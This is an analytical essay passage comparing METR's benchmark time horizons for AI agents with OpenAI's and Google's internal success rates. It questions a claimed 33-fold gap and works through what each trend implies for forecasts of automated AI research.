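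OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This can be consistent with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, because OpenAI's definition allows for human direction and the 35% was measured without it.

The ratios in the next section imply that Google's internal 80% horizon is lower still, at about nine minutes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and says people remain involved even where some components are becoming automated.

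### Naam's 33-fold gap

The technology writer Naam (2026) used such figures to challenge extrapolations from METR's chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He converted models' ECI scores into 80% time horizons on METR's scale and compared them with the companies' internal horizons. For matching models, the converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best model on 1 September 2026, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

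The ratio of 133 implies an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI, which is close to the 16 minutes in the table. Naam's reading of OpenAI's data therefore looks reasonable, but his figures for METR's scale are weaker because nobody measured them. His 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is almost the same as the longest 50% horizon METR reported in November. At METR's usual ratios, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would mean an 80% horizon of roughly 2.5 to 7 hours, or 12 to 34 times OpenAI's internal horizon. The 133-fold gap is probably much too large, and a 33-fold gap is at the top of the plausible range.

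The two kinds of horizon also measure human time differently. METR uses the hours a skilled newcomer would need, while OpenAI estimates the hours "a human" would need. If that human is a researcher who already knows the code, OpenAI's horizons would be 5 to 18 times longer when measured in newcomers' hours, and a 33-fold gap would shrink to about 2- to 7-fold.

Some failures at work aren't the agent's fault. A researcher might ask for something impossible, or forget to give the agent access to a file. Suppose one task in ten is impossible for reasons like these. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the agent then has to succeed on 89% of the rest. With a slope of 0.6, this cuts the measured 80% horizon by 55%, but the 50% horizon by only 23%. METR removes or repairs faulty tasks, but a company's records include them.

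Both differences make the gap in ability look bigger than it is, but others could make it look smaller. Researchers learn what agents are good at and may give them mostly those jobs, and the classifier may count a result as a success even if the researcher later discards it. The remaining gap is probably real. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks assigned by employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. But the data are compatible with a gap anywhere from about 2-fold to about 30-fold, so a figure of 33 is too precise.

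### A delay or a growing gap

People who trust the time-horizon trend can accept Naam's figure and change their forecasts only moderately. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, real work would trail the benchmark by 18 months. The delay would be 19 months for Google's 41-fold gap and ten months for a 7-fold gap. Kwa and colleagues similarly argued in 2025 that even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten, the trend still led in under a decade to agents that could do many software tasks lasting days or weeks.

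This works only if the gap stays constant. Naam argues that it is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The table of OpenAI's success rates partly supports him. Over the seven months from March, a horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would have doubled 1.9 times. The implied 50% horizon doubled 1.4 times, or once every five months, so the gap grew by about half. The implied 80% horizon doubled only 0.4 times, so that gap tripled.

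A forecast depends heavily on which of these trends it uses. The next table shows how long the internal 80% horizon would take to rise from 16 minutes to eight hours under each one.

| If the internal 80% horizon grows | Doubling time | Time to reach eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as METR's latest trend (constant gap) | 3.6 months | about 18 months |
| As fast as the internal 50% horizon | 5 months | about 2 years |
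| As it did from March to October 2026 | 19 months | about 7½ years |

The last row deserves little weight. In log-odds, success improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which held down the fitted 80% horizon. The same can happen with METR's 80% horizon. Actual success rates on 15-minute tasks would test Naam's claim much better, because if agents really are unreliable on them, that matters to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

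OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents, and that it had updated its method for this comparison. If people assign harder tasks as agents improve, success rates rise more slowly than ability, even among tasks of similar length. OpenAI could reduce this problem by giving each new model the same set of old internal tasks, though that set would eventually saturate too.

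*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) makes the broader claim that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Reinforcement learning gives a good reason to expect a chasm, but the evidence that it is growing is weaker, so for now its growth is a plausible prediction rather than a measured trend. In METR's 2025 data, progress on messier tasks kept pace with progress on less messy ones. Models have since improved at designing evaluations, though nobody can say how fast in comparable units.

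The same three researchers argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. That could explain weak results in the wider economy, but it explains much less of the gap at OpenAI, where the success rates cover only tasks that researchers have already given to agents. Researchers there have also adopted agents quickly. At list prices, the median researcher's daily use of agents was worth more than $600 in mid-August and $2,400 in October, though part of the increase may come from a switch to more expensive models.

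OpenAI points out another limit in its September report, and it affects even quick adopters. As agents take over some tasks, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' time and hold back the rest. If agents did three quarters of a project's work instantly and people did the remaining quarter at their old speed, the project would finish four times as fast. Longer horizons on the automated three quarters would not speed it up further.
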